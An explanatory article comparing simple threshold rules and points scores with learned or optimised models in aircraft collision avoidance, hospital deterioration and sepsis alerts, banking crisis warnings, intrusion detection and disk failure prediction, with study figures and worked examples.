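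Tau assumes that the two aircraft will keep closing at the same speed. Since one might turn towards the other, the designers added a "modified tau" that allows for some acceleration. TCAS accumulated many such adjustments over several decades, and Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the justification for some of its rules "has been lost". Changing one part of the logic could have unexpected effects elsewhere. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

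Many of its commands are probably unnecessary. In US data that Holland and colleagues cite, more than 80% came during normal operations. About half came when one aircraft was deliberately passing 500 feet above or below another under visual flight procedures.

### How ACAS X decides

The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in 2009. Its designers, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out the best command for each situation.

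1. *Weighted samples.* TCAS keeps a single best estimate of where each aircraft is and how it is moving. ACAS X keeps a set of possible positions and velocities, each with a weight that reflects how likely it is.
2. *A Markov decision process.* This is a model that gives, for every situation and every command, the probability of each situation one second later. It allows for pilots who respond late or not at all. In an early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined, a pilot who heard a first command to climb had a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it.
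3. *A cost function.* The designers assign a very high cost to a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They assign lower costs to issuing a command, strengthening it or reversing it.
4. *A lookup table.* The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft pass and works backwards, one second at a time, to find the expected cost of every command in every situation.
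5. *An advisory.* In flight, ACAS X looks up its weighted samples in the table once a second and selects the command with the lowest expected cost. Often this is no command at all.

For the fourth step, let *T*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost of choosing command *a* in situation *s* with *t* seconds left, and let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the immediate cost of that command. Then

*T*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *T*ₜ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

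The sum covers every situation *s*′ that could follow, and the minimum picks the best command *a*′ for that situation. At *t* = 0, the cost is that of a near-collision if the aircraft are too close, and zero otherwise.

The minimum matters because it accounts for the chance to act later. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 units and a command costs 5. The risk is 2% if the pilot never gets a command and 0.1% if the command comes now. Never issuing a command has an expected cost of 20, while issuing one now has an expected cost of 5 + 1 = 6, so the simple cost-loss rule favours issuing it now. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will level off within the next second and remove the danger. If it doesn't, a command then still cuts the risk to 0.5%, for a total expected cost of 5 + 5 = 10. Waiting has an expected cost of only 0.3 × 10 = 3.

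When two aircraft approach each other at the same height, the early version of ACAS X waits a long time before sounding an alarm, because it is better to see which way the other aircraft moves and then send the pilot the opposite way. A simpler system could sound an alarm whenever the probability of a collision reached a threshold. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that such a system wouldn't be optimal but might come close.

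The pilot never sees these probabilities. ACAS X uses the same commands as TCAS, so the pilot still hears "climb" or "descend" and has a few seconds to respond. Once the designers have computed the table, ACAS X is a rule trigger, like a score with a fixed threshold. Comparing the two systems shows whether probabilities help engineers write better triggers, but not whether pilots would do better with a probability than with a command.

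### Results in simulation

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months tuning ACAS X. They compared its *risk ratio* with that of TCAS in millions of encounters generated from US radar data. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| From near-collisions that the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
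| From near-collisions that the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |

ACAS X therefore left about 59% less risk than TCAS. In simulations of more than 100,000 real encounters from busy US airspace, it also issued 28% fewer of the disruptive commands that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The reduction in alerts of all kinds is less clear, because it is given as 59% in the paper's abstract and summary table but 50% in the body. Figures for individual airport areas range from 43% to 67%, so they don't show which is right.

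The first version reversed its commands nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The table was optimal for the penalties the designers had chosen, but the penalty for reversing was too low. They raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal. An infinite penalty is a hard rule, because no risk of collision can justify a second reversal. By the ninth version, reversals were about two thirds less common than with TCAS.

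Human judgement therefore played a large part in ACAS X too. Engineers examined hundreds of encounters by hand, decided which behaviour was unacceptable, and adjusted the system's penalties until that behaviour stopped. They also tested the final version on the same kinds of encounters that had guided the changes, so the results may overstate how well it would perform in new ones.

The Dutch study is a more independent test of ACAS Xa, the variant meant for large aircraft, and used a development version. It also cites simulations of encounters modelled on European radar data, in which ACAS Xa improved safety by a more modest 16% to 24% if pilots followed its commands, and by 47% if one of them didn't.

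In the Dutch simulations, TCAS and ACAS Xa both prevented nearly all collisions between aircraft on straight paths when both pilots responded. If one pilot ignored the commands, a near-collision still happened in about 1 in 210 of these encounters with TCAS and 1 in 450 with ACAS Xa. When the simulation allowed for pilots who reacted at different speeds, ACAS Xa lost its advantage in encounters where aircraft both turned and changed their rate of climb. It was also more likely than TCAS to cause a near-collision in an otherwise safe encounter when the aircraft were changing their rate of climb. The simulated encounters don't represent the mix in any real airspace, so they can't give an overall risk ratio.

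The study also found a weakness in the usual test method, which simulates each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then adjusts the final distance between the aircraft to allow for altimeter errors. A small error can change the command itself. Two runs of one encounter, with the same flight paths, ended with the aircraft 1,380 feet and 53 feet apart because slightly different sensor errors had led TCAS to issue different commands. The usual method therefore tends to underestimate the risk, especially for ACAS Xa. In encounters with turns but no changes in the rate of climb, it underestimated the risk by 39% for ACAS Xa and 5% for TCAS, compared with direct simulation of the errors. The study suggests that ACAS Xa's designers may have tuned its costs to do well on these flawed estimates.

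Whether pilots followed the commands mattered far more than which system they had. If each pilot has an independent 10% chance of ignoring every command, both will ignore them in 1% of encounters, and better logic cannot help in those. With such pilots, the probability of a near-collision was between 1.0% and 2.1% in encounters that would otherwise have ended in one. With pilots who always responded in the standard way, it was below 0.4%. The 10% assumption may be too low, since the Dutch study cites US data from 2008 to 2016 in which pilots followed only 62% of initial commands to climb or descend, excluding approaches to parallel runways.

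### Checking a table of numbers

An engineer can read TCAS's rules, even if nobody remembers the reason for all of them, but ACAS X's table contains no such rules. Kochenderfer and colleagues recognised in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the logic directly, so regulators would have to trust the method that produced it as well as the results of simulations and flight tests.

Simulations can easily miss a dangerous situation that almost never arises. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore used *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the probability of an event from every possible starting point in a simplified model. They found that the early version of ACAS X might give no command when two aircraft were flying level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of passing, even though a near-collision was likely. This was a side effect of the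 penalties used to choose the system's commands. From the worst starting point, the chance of reaching such a situation was only 0.3%.

The researchers also found cases in which ACAS X issued a command, withdrew it and then issued another. The cost function penalised a direct switch from "climb" to "descend", but not one with a brief silence in between. A reviewer might have noticed such a loophole in a written rule, but to find it in the cost function, the researchers had to think of the problem first and then search for it.

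The calculations confirmed that the risk depends heavily on the pilot. From the worst starting point, the probability of a near-collision was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded at once, it was about 2 in 100 million. Both figures come from a simplified model, and the calculated risk fell when von Essen and Giannakopoulou divided the heights and climb rates more finely. The ratio is therefore more informative than either figure.

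As of November 2023, international standards still required TCAS on commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xa was its intended successor.

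## Do learned risk scores beat warning rules in hospitals?

Hospitals keep detailed records, so researchers can run several warning systems on the same past patients and see which would have flagged those who got worse. The best learned score clearly beats the points scores that nurses can add up by hand, but some widely used learned scores don't. Whether better predictions save lives is much less certain.

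### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 adult hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health System hospitals. NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are points scores. The study classes the other three, all proprietary, as artificial intelligence. They are the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index, and eCART, which uses boosted trees. Epic's records software covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022.

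A patient counted as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 4.6% of stays. To compare precision fairly, the researchers set two thresholds for each score, one matching the hit rate of a NEWS total of 5 (about half) and one matching the false positive rate of a NEWS total of 7 (about 1.5%).

| Score | Type | AUROC | Precision at matched hit rate | Precision at matched false positive rate | Median warning at matched false positive rate |
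|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

MEWS has so few possible totals that the threshold closest to the matched hit rate caught only 44% of deteriorations, so its 8.2% makes it look slightly better than it should. At the matched hit rate, all six scores gave a median warning of at least 20 hours.

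Over whole hospital stays, NEWS's lower threshold would have flagged 115,301 patients and eCART's 73,761, or 36% fewer. eCART would have caught 13,989 deteriorations and NEWS 14,055. The Epic index, although a statistical model, did worse than NEWS, a simple points rule, flagging 6,170 more patients and catching 370 fewer deteriorations.

The researchers counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. At its higher threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median warning time was zero regardless of how early it flagged the others.

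Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Its boosted trees can find combinations of signs, and it has far more inputs, including trends. For example, it uses a patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure over the previous 24 hours, which none of the other five scores do. Trends probably help it avoid false alarms about patients whose readings are always abnormal. The study can't show how much each reason contributes, so a points score that included trends might close part of the gap.

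Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, have a financial interest in the winning score, eCART. Both reported a patent on it that earns royalties, and Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for it. Two Yale researchers with no declared interests shared the statistical analysis, and the US National Institutes of Health funded the study.

The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the hospitals' systems produced the Epic and Rothman scores at the time, whereas the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from the records. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores, so a warning that helped them prevent a decline counted as a false alarm. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which suggests that this effect was small. However, in two of three earlier studies elsewhere, which defined deterioration differently,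 the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

### Larger comparisons

The same group tested eCART on more patients in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on data from Illinois hospitals and tested it on 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states. Its AUROC was 0.834, versus 0.766 for NEWS. Both figures are lower than at Yale, but the gap is almost the same. The two studies probably share some patients, since two of the four states were Connecticut and Rhode Island.

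At a hit rate of about 50%, eCART had a precision of 9.0%, compared with 5.4% for NEWS. An older version of eCART, which used logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.775, barely better than NEWS. The researchers suggest that the new version gained from boosted trees, trends or more recent training data, but they didn't test these separately.

The new version also ran live on 205,946 admissions, where its AUROC was 0.828. In a large subset of these, scores recalculated from the records did slightly better than the live scores, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.817. An advantage of that size would explain little of the gap between eCART and the Epic index at Yale.

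eCART's predicted risks agreed closely with outcomes at low scores but were too low at high ones. The number that staff see is a rescaled score from 0 to 100, and it is easy to misread as a percentage. At Yale, deterioration followed only 17% of the readings at or above 94.

A systematic review, *Statistical Modeling and Aggregate-Weighted Scoring Systems in Prediction of Mortality* (2019), found six studies that compared statistical models with points scores on general wards. The statistical models did better in all six, with a mean AUROC of 0.80 against 0.73. The review also estimates that staff would have to check 4.9 patients to find one real case with a statistical model and 7.1 with a points score. The second figure comes from a simulation that assumed a false positive rate of 13% for points scores. With the simulation's hit rate of 51% and base rate of 4%, Bayes' rule gives a precision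 of 14%, or one real case in 7.1. If the true false positive rate were 8%, the difference in the number of patients to check would almost disappear.

Better discrimination may also have little practical value. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint on 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals, compares NEWS with a boosted-tree model that also used laboratory results and medical history. For predicting death within 24 hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.932 and NEWS had 0.902. But the model's net benefit exceeded that of NEWS by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients.

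The preprint calls this gain marginal, but whether it is marginal depends on how many patients die within 24 hours. If 20 in 10,000 did, a perfect model's net benefit would be 20 per 10,000, and a gain of 1.8 would be a useful share of that. The preprint also tested NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, which reduced net benefit by up to 1.7 per 10,000. It estimates that skipping those two measurements would free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year for other care. Given these figures, a hospital might reasonably prefer a simpler rule to a better model.

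### Alert burden in intensive care

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of alert burden. The study covers the paediatric intensive care unit (PICU) at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which already had a rule-based tool that flagged children with known risk factors. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model called P-WIN on admissions from 2014 to 2020, then simulated its alerts on 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022. An emergency, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, counted as caught if an alert came in the 24 hours before it.

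| | Emergencies caught | Alerts per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 38% | 0.10 |
| P-WIN, same alert burden | 66% | 0.10 |
| P-WIN, same hit rate | 38% | 0.03 |
| P-WIN, higher hit rate | 80% | 0.20 |

In a unit with 100 patients, the rule-based tool would raise about ten alerts a day. P-WIN could catch the same number of emergencies with about three alerts a day, or more than twice that number with about twenty.

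The study also shows how much precision depends on what counts as a case. When Mehta and colleagues tested P-WIN on selected moments, with an 80% hit rate two hours ahead, it raised 1.6 alerts for each real case it found. When they simulated hourly predictions throughout each stay, it flagged 9.3 admissions for each one with an emergency. Counting admissions understates the work, because one child can set off many false alarms. The rule-based tool flagged only 1.6 times as many admissions as P-WIN for each one with an emergency, but it raised over three times as many alerts per day.

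P-WIN's advantage might be smaller elsewhere, since the researchers trained and tested it at one hospital. Also, 335 of its 550 inputs describe drugs staff had given. A doctor who orders a drug may already be worried about the child, so the model may partly be detecting that worry. The researchers reply that most of the model's strongest predictors are vital signs.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) measured this effect in a model for cardiac intensive care. The full model had an AUROC of 0.816. A version that used only 29 inputs about how staff documented and managed the patient, with no physiological readings, reached 0.767. Removing those 29 inputs from the full model reduced its AUROC by only 0.007, so the physiological readings contained much of the same information.

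Very large advantages over NEWS deserve extra scrutiny. Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, tried to predict which emergency patients at a hospital in Salford, England, would die or need critical care within 24 hours. A language model that read the triage notes along with test results and other data had an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for NEWS. The model's inputs included the patient's main diagnosis and the admitting specialty. If staff entered either after the patient had started to deteriorate, that entry could have revealed part of the outcome. With only the notes and demographic details, average precision was 0.55.

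### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a separate model for sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression that scored patients from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported, and it was poorly calibrated. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients, about one in eight of whom had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while flagging 18% of patients at random would have missed 82%.

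Epic's own figures were better partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already. A later study of two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the alert's false positive rate was similar to a random alert's.

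In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 stays at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

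| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold for a 60% hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

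These hit rates leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count, because the model is unreliable until then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

The precision figures also treat a whole hospital stay as one case. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and when each prediction above the threshold was counted as an alert, only 2% to 4% of alerts came within the four hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar drop in precision for the same version of the model elsewhere. The model's precision was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per prediction, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the workload but doesn't make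 the remaining alerts more accurate.

The second version is also a learned score, so the first version's failure doesn't count against learned scores in general. Hospitals could have found the problem sooner by testing the model on their own patients before relying on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

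### Better predictions and fewer deaths

An accurate warning helps a patient only if staff learn something new from it in time to give a treatment that works. The 2019 review cites a study in which doctors' and nurses' combined judgement predicted death with an AUROC of 0.90, so in many cases a correct alert may add nothing to what staff already know.

The most encouraging results come from two programmes that used logistic regression. Edelson and colleagues report that deaths among high-risk patients fell after hospitals introduced Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor and an earlier version of eCART. In the eCART study, staff also moved patients to intensive care sooner and checked their vital signs more often, which makes it more plausible that the alerts helped. The Kaiser study found no such change in care. The earlier version of eCART later proved barely better than NEWS at ranking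 patients, so the hospitals' response to the alerts may have mattered more than the model's quality.

Points scores have similar evidence in their favour. Watson and colleagues cite hospital reports that deaths from sepsis and acute illness fell by 20%, and cardiac arrests by half, after staff began using scores such as NEWS. These before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence for either type of score, because treatments, staffing and the mix of patients also change over time.

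Other studies found little or no benefit. The 2019 review describes a hospital alert based on NEWS that didn't improve outcomes and that nurses often disregarded, and a randomised trial in which alerts to a rapid response team may have shortened hospital stays by a day but didn't affect deaths or transfers to intensive care. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a systematic review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

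A small study at Stanford had a more positive result, even though it used the Epic Deterioration Index. Patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely than patients below it to need a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest. Since the index had rated them as higher risk, the difference suggests that the response to the alert helped them. The study doesn't show whether that response prevented deaths.

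A small trial could easily miss a real effect on deaths. At the higher threshold in the Yale comparison, eCART would have caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS. If staff would have noticed two thirds of these anyway, and an earlier response saved one in ten of the remaining 491 patients, switching to eCART would prevent about 49 of the 7,600 deaths in the study, or 0.6%. A trial would need about 18 million patients in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. Even if an earlier response saved all 491, the trial would need about 180,000 patients in each group.

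## When do simple rules match or beat statistical models?

eCART's developers had many thousands of deteriorations to train it on, and patients don't disguise their symptoms to get past the monitor. Supporters of simple rules say that rules do best in less favourable conditions, where failures are few, circumstances change or an adversary is trying to avoid detection. They also value rules because people can audit them. Measured comparisons support some of this, although the simple method that wins is sometimes a small statistical model.

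### Few failures: banking crises

Central banks watch for signs of a banking crisis so they can tighten regulation in time. An older method, the *signals approach*, uses rule triggers. Analysts take an indicator such as credit growth, find the threshold that best separated past pre-crisis periods from calm ones, and issue a warning whenever the indicator crosses it. Economists also use logistic regression, which they call a *logit* model.

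In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (2018; journal version 2019), Beutel, List and von Schweinitz compared a logit model with four machine-learning methods. Their data covered 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. Each model used up to ten indicators, including credit, house prices and the current account, to estimate the probability that a crisis would start 5 to 12 quarters later. The researchers tested the models on each quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, refitting them each time using only the data available by then.

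The warnings were scored by "relative usefulness". When missed crises and false alarms get equal weight, this equals the hit rate minus the false positive rate, the measure Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. A model that scores zero is no better than always warning or never warning.

| Method, using all ten indicators | On data used to fit it | On later data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
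| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares each quarter with similar past ones) | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between the two classes) | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest classified the data it was fitted to almost perfectly and was useless on later data. Even a perfect model shouldn't score close to 1. Suppose half of all quarters carry an 80% risk of a crisis and the other half 20%. A forecaster who knows these risks exactly and warns when the risk is above 50% will catch 80% of crises and raise false alarms in 20% of calm quarters. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.6. The forest's score of 0.99 therefore suggests that it had fitted chance details of particular crises.

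Logit's lead was smaller with fewer indicators. With only credit and asset prices, logit scored 0.37 and the other methods scored 0.20 to 0.25. With only general economic indicators, such as GDP and inflation, every method scored below zero.

The data set has 171 pre-crisis quarters, but they come from only 22 crises. Successive quarters before the same crisis are very similar, so the data contain fewer than 171 independent examples. Ordinary cross-validation therefore overestimates performance, because it can put one quarter in the training set and a very similar one in the test set. Beutel and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies favoured random forests.

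An earlier study by Holopainen and Sarlin did test its models on later data, and most machine-learning methods still beat logit. More than 95% of its pre-crisis periods fell in the test window, so the first models had almost no crises to learn from. Beutel and colleagues suspect that a few influential observations determined the result. They may be right, but the result still counts somewhat against the claim that scarcity favours simple models, because failures were even scarcer in that study than in theirs. A single event, the crisis of 2007–08, also dominates Beutel and colleagues' own test.

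The study is better evidence for simple statistical models than for rules, because it didn't test the signals approach. It also gives little support to the idea that old data becomes harmful as the world changes. Governments controlled finance more tightly in the 1970s, so the researchers tried leaving out the first ten years of data, but this made the logit model's forecasts worse.

### Rules for failing banks

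Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, make a more direct case for rules. They split a model's prediction error into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains when a method's predictions are averaged over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Noise is error that no method can remove. A rule that ignores most of the evidence tends to have high bias, but it has low variance because it has few or no numbers to estimate. When data are scarce, its lower variance can more than make up for its higher bias.

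The researchers looked at large banks from several countries at the end of 2006 and asked which would fail in the coming crisis. They counted many rescued banks as failures, since few banks formally defaulted. Their *fast-and-frugal tree* asks up to four questions in order, and each one can settle the matter:

1. Is the bank's capital less than 4.1% of its total assets (its leverage ratio)? If so, raise a red flag.
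2. Is its stock-market value less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding, which comes mostly from other financial institutions and markets, below about $177 billion? If so, give it a green flag.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, give it a green flag. Otherwise, raise a red one.

UBS got a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. A regression might have let its healthy-looking market value and deposits offset that low ratio. Wachovia passed the first two questions. It had too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third, but it got one at the fourth. It then failed, partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the tree's questions cover.

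| Rule | Hit rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% | 0.39 |
| Four-question tree | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Tree without the wholesale question | 87% | 63% | 0.24 |

If hit rate and false positive rate are weighted equally, the single threshold beats both trees. The four-question tree is better only if one extra percentage point of hit rate is worth nearly two extra points of false positive rate. A regulator who fears missing a failing bank might accept that, but these figures come from the same banks used to set the thresholds.

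For a fairer test, Aikman and colleagues repeatedly fitted their methods to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest. The logit model did about as well as trees built by an algorithm, doing better with four indicators and tending to do worse with three. The hand-built trees did slightly better than the algorithm's trees with either number, but their designers had chosen the indicators after seeing which ones worked best in this crisis. All the banks also faced the same crisis, so the test can't show whether the rules would work in a different one.

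### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people often don't need to fit weights. They can put the predictors on a common scale, give each the correct sign and add them up.

Equal weights can work well because different weighted sums of the same correlated warning signs tend to agree. Suppose the best forecast gives one sign twice the weight of another, and the two signs have a correlation of 0.5. An equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.98 with that forecast. Fitted weights would have to be very accurate to do better, and a few failures are too little data to estimate them that accurately. Overlapping signs were also one reason why many ways of forecasting hail gave similar results.

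The leverage ratio is a similar case, since it weights all assets equally, while the official capital ratio of the time gave safer assets less weight. At each ratio's best threshold, the hit rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 0.40 for the leverage ratio and 0.22 for the official one.

Equal weighting still requires someone to know which predictors matter. If one useful predictor is summed with nine useless, unrelated ones, the total has a correlation of only 0.32 with the useful one. Fitted weights can also work when failures are few if the method penalises large weights, as ridge regression did in the mental health simulations. Having few failures is therefore a reason to restrain a model's weights, and fixing them in advance is the most extreme way to do so.

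### Adversaries and new attacks

A network monitor can look for the signatures of known attacks or for *anomalies*, which are departures from a learned model of normal traffic. Signatures can't catch an attack that doesn't resemble a known one. Anomaly detection may be able to, which would be an advantage because attackers keep inventing new methods.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) found that network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research. They argue that finding attacks is unlike the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks without having seen any like them. Ordinary traffic is so varied that much of it looks unusual, and an analyst can't tell what is wrong from that alone. Errors also have serious consequences, and because attacks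 are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low.

This evidence shows what people adopted, not how many attacks each method would catch on the same network. Later reviews give reasons to distrust many of the existing measurements. In 2022, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues examined 30 machine learning papers from leading security conferences and found methodological pitfalls in all of them, such as unrepresentative data and testing only in laboratory conditions.

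Novelty alone is thus a poor argument for signatures. Signatures are useful because an analyst who gets an alarm knows which attack to look for. Slides for a Stanford course that draws on Sommer and Paxson's work recommend giving a learned detector a narrow task and training it to recognise defined classes instead of outliers. They also suggest using machine learning to find which features matter, then building ordinary detectors from them.

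An adversary who learns a rule's threshold can stay just on the safe side of it. Something like this may have happened in banking, where the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks. Unlike most other banks, they already had to keep the ratio above a legal minimum. Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will try to game any regulation and that gaming is easier to spot when the rules are simple, but they offer no measurement of this.

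### Disk drives: a case against fixed thresholds

No adversary is trying to hide hard drive failures, and large storage companies see many of them. Drives monitor themselves with a system called SMART, which tracks measurements such as error counts and raises a warning when one crosses the manufacturer's threshold. Manufacturers set these thresholds to limit false alarms, which lead customers to return good drives. They estimate that the thresholds catch only 3–10% of failing drives, at a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

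In 2002, Gordon Hughes, Joseph Murray and colleagues tried replacing the thresholds with a *rank-sum test*. The test pools a drive's recent readings with stored readings from healthy drives, sorts them all, and adds up the ranks of the recent ones. Suppose there are three recent readings and five stored ones. If the recent readings are the three highest, their ranks are 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 21. If the drive is healthy, all 56 ways to place the three readings among the eight ranks are equally likely, so a total that high has a probability of 1 in 56, or 1.8%. A real test uses many more readings, which allows a much lower false positive rate.

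At a false positive rate of 0.2%, the new tests caught three to four times as many failing drives as the thresholds did, and the best test caught 40–60% of them. If 100 drives in 10,000 fail in a year, a test that catches half of them at this false positive rate gives 50 correct warnings and about 20 false ones. By the manufacturers' figures, the thresholds would give 3 to 10 correct warnings and about 10 false ones.

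The rank-sum test also compares its result with a fixed limit, so it is still a rule trigger. It does better because it checks whether a whole set of readings is unusual for a healthy drive. It is also simple enough to run on the drive's own processor. Murray, Hughes and Kreutz-Delgado (2005), in *Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Failures in Hard Drives*, later compared such tests with several machine-learning methods, including one they had designed for very low false positive rates. The rank-sum test and the better learned methods considerably outperformed the thresholds.

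Some newer neural networks have caught every failing drive in their test data with a false positive rate of 0.02%. Other results are far more modest. For example, a predictor from the storage company Backblaze would catch 60% of failures, but with four or five false alarms for each correct warning. These results are hard to compare because researchers use such different drives and measures.

### Fitting points and rules to data

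Fitting a monitor's points to past cases, rather than choosing them by hand, still produces a score people can audit. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method that searches for the points that best predict the outcomes. It works like logistic regression, but restricts the weights to small whole numbers and can limit how many signs the score uses. Each total corresponds to a probability.

The factory's overheating model already has this form, with 3 points for a rising temperature, 2 for low pressure and an intercept of −7. Suppose engineers also give 1 point for unusual vibration.

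| Total points | Probability of overheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 27% |

An operator can add up the points by hand, and anyone whose cost-loss ratio is 1% should respond at a total of 3 or more. NEWS can also be added up by hand, but it doesn't provide probabilities. The engineers would still have to check the table against new outcomes, as with any model. Using a short list of signs can also reduce accuracy, and eCART's lead over NEWS suggests that the reduction can be large when trends matter.

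Machine learning can also propose complete rules for experts to edit. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, with 214 cancer patients who lived at home and recorded their symptoms in a phone app. They aimed to predict unplanned consultations and hospital admissions up to three days ahead. Only 166 of the 16,670 daily diary entries, about 1%, came from days when the system should have raised an alarm.

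The researchers first asked an expert to write the rules unaided. The expert listed combinations such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough, or weight gain with shortness of breath, but these rules caught none of the unplanned visits. The expert's knowledge of how complications develop was evidently not enough to find the right combinations and cutoffs for what patients type into an app.

A rule-learning program did somewhat better. When the researchers weighted missed cases and false alarms equally, it produced no rules, because failures were so rare that never raising an alarm scored best. They then weighted a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm. In a test on new patients, the learned rules flagged 6 of the 32 entries that called for an alarm and raised 122 false alarms, a precision of 5%. Flagging the same number of entries at random would have caught one or two.

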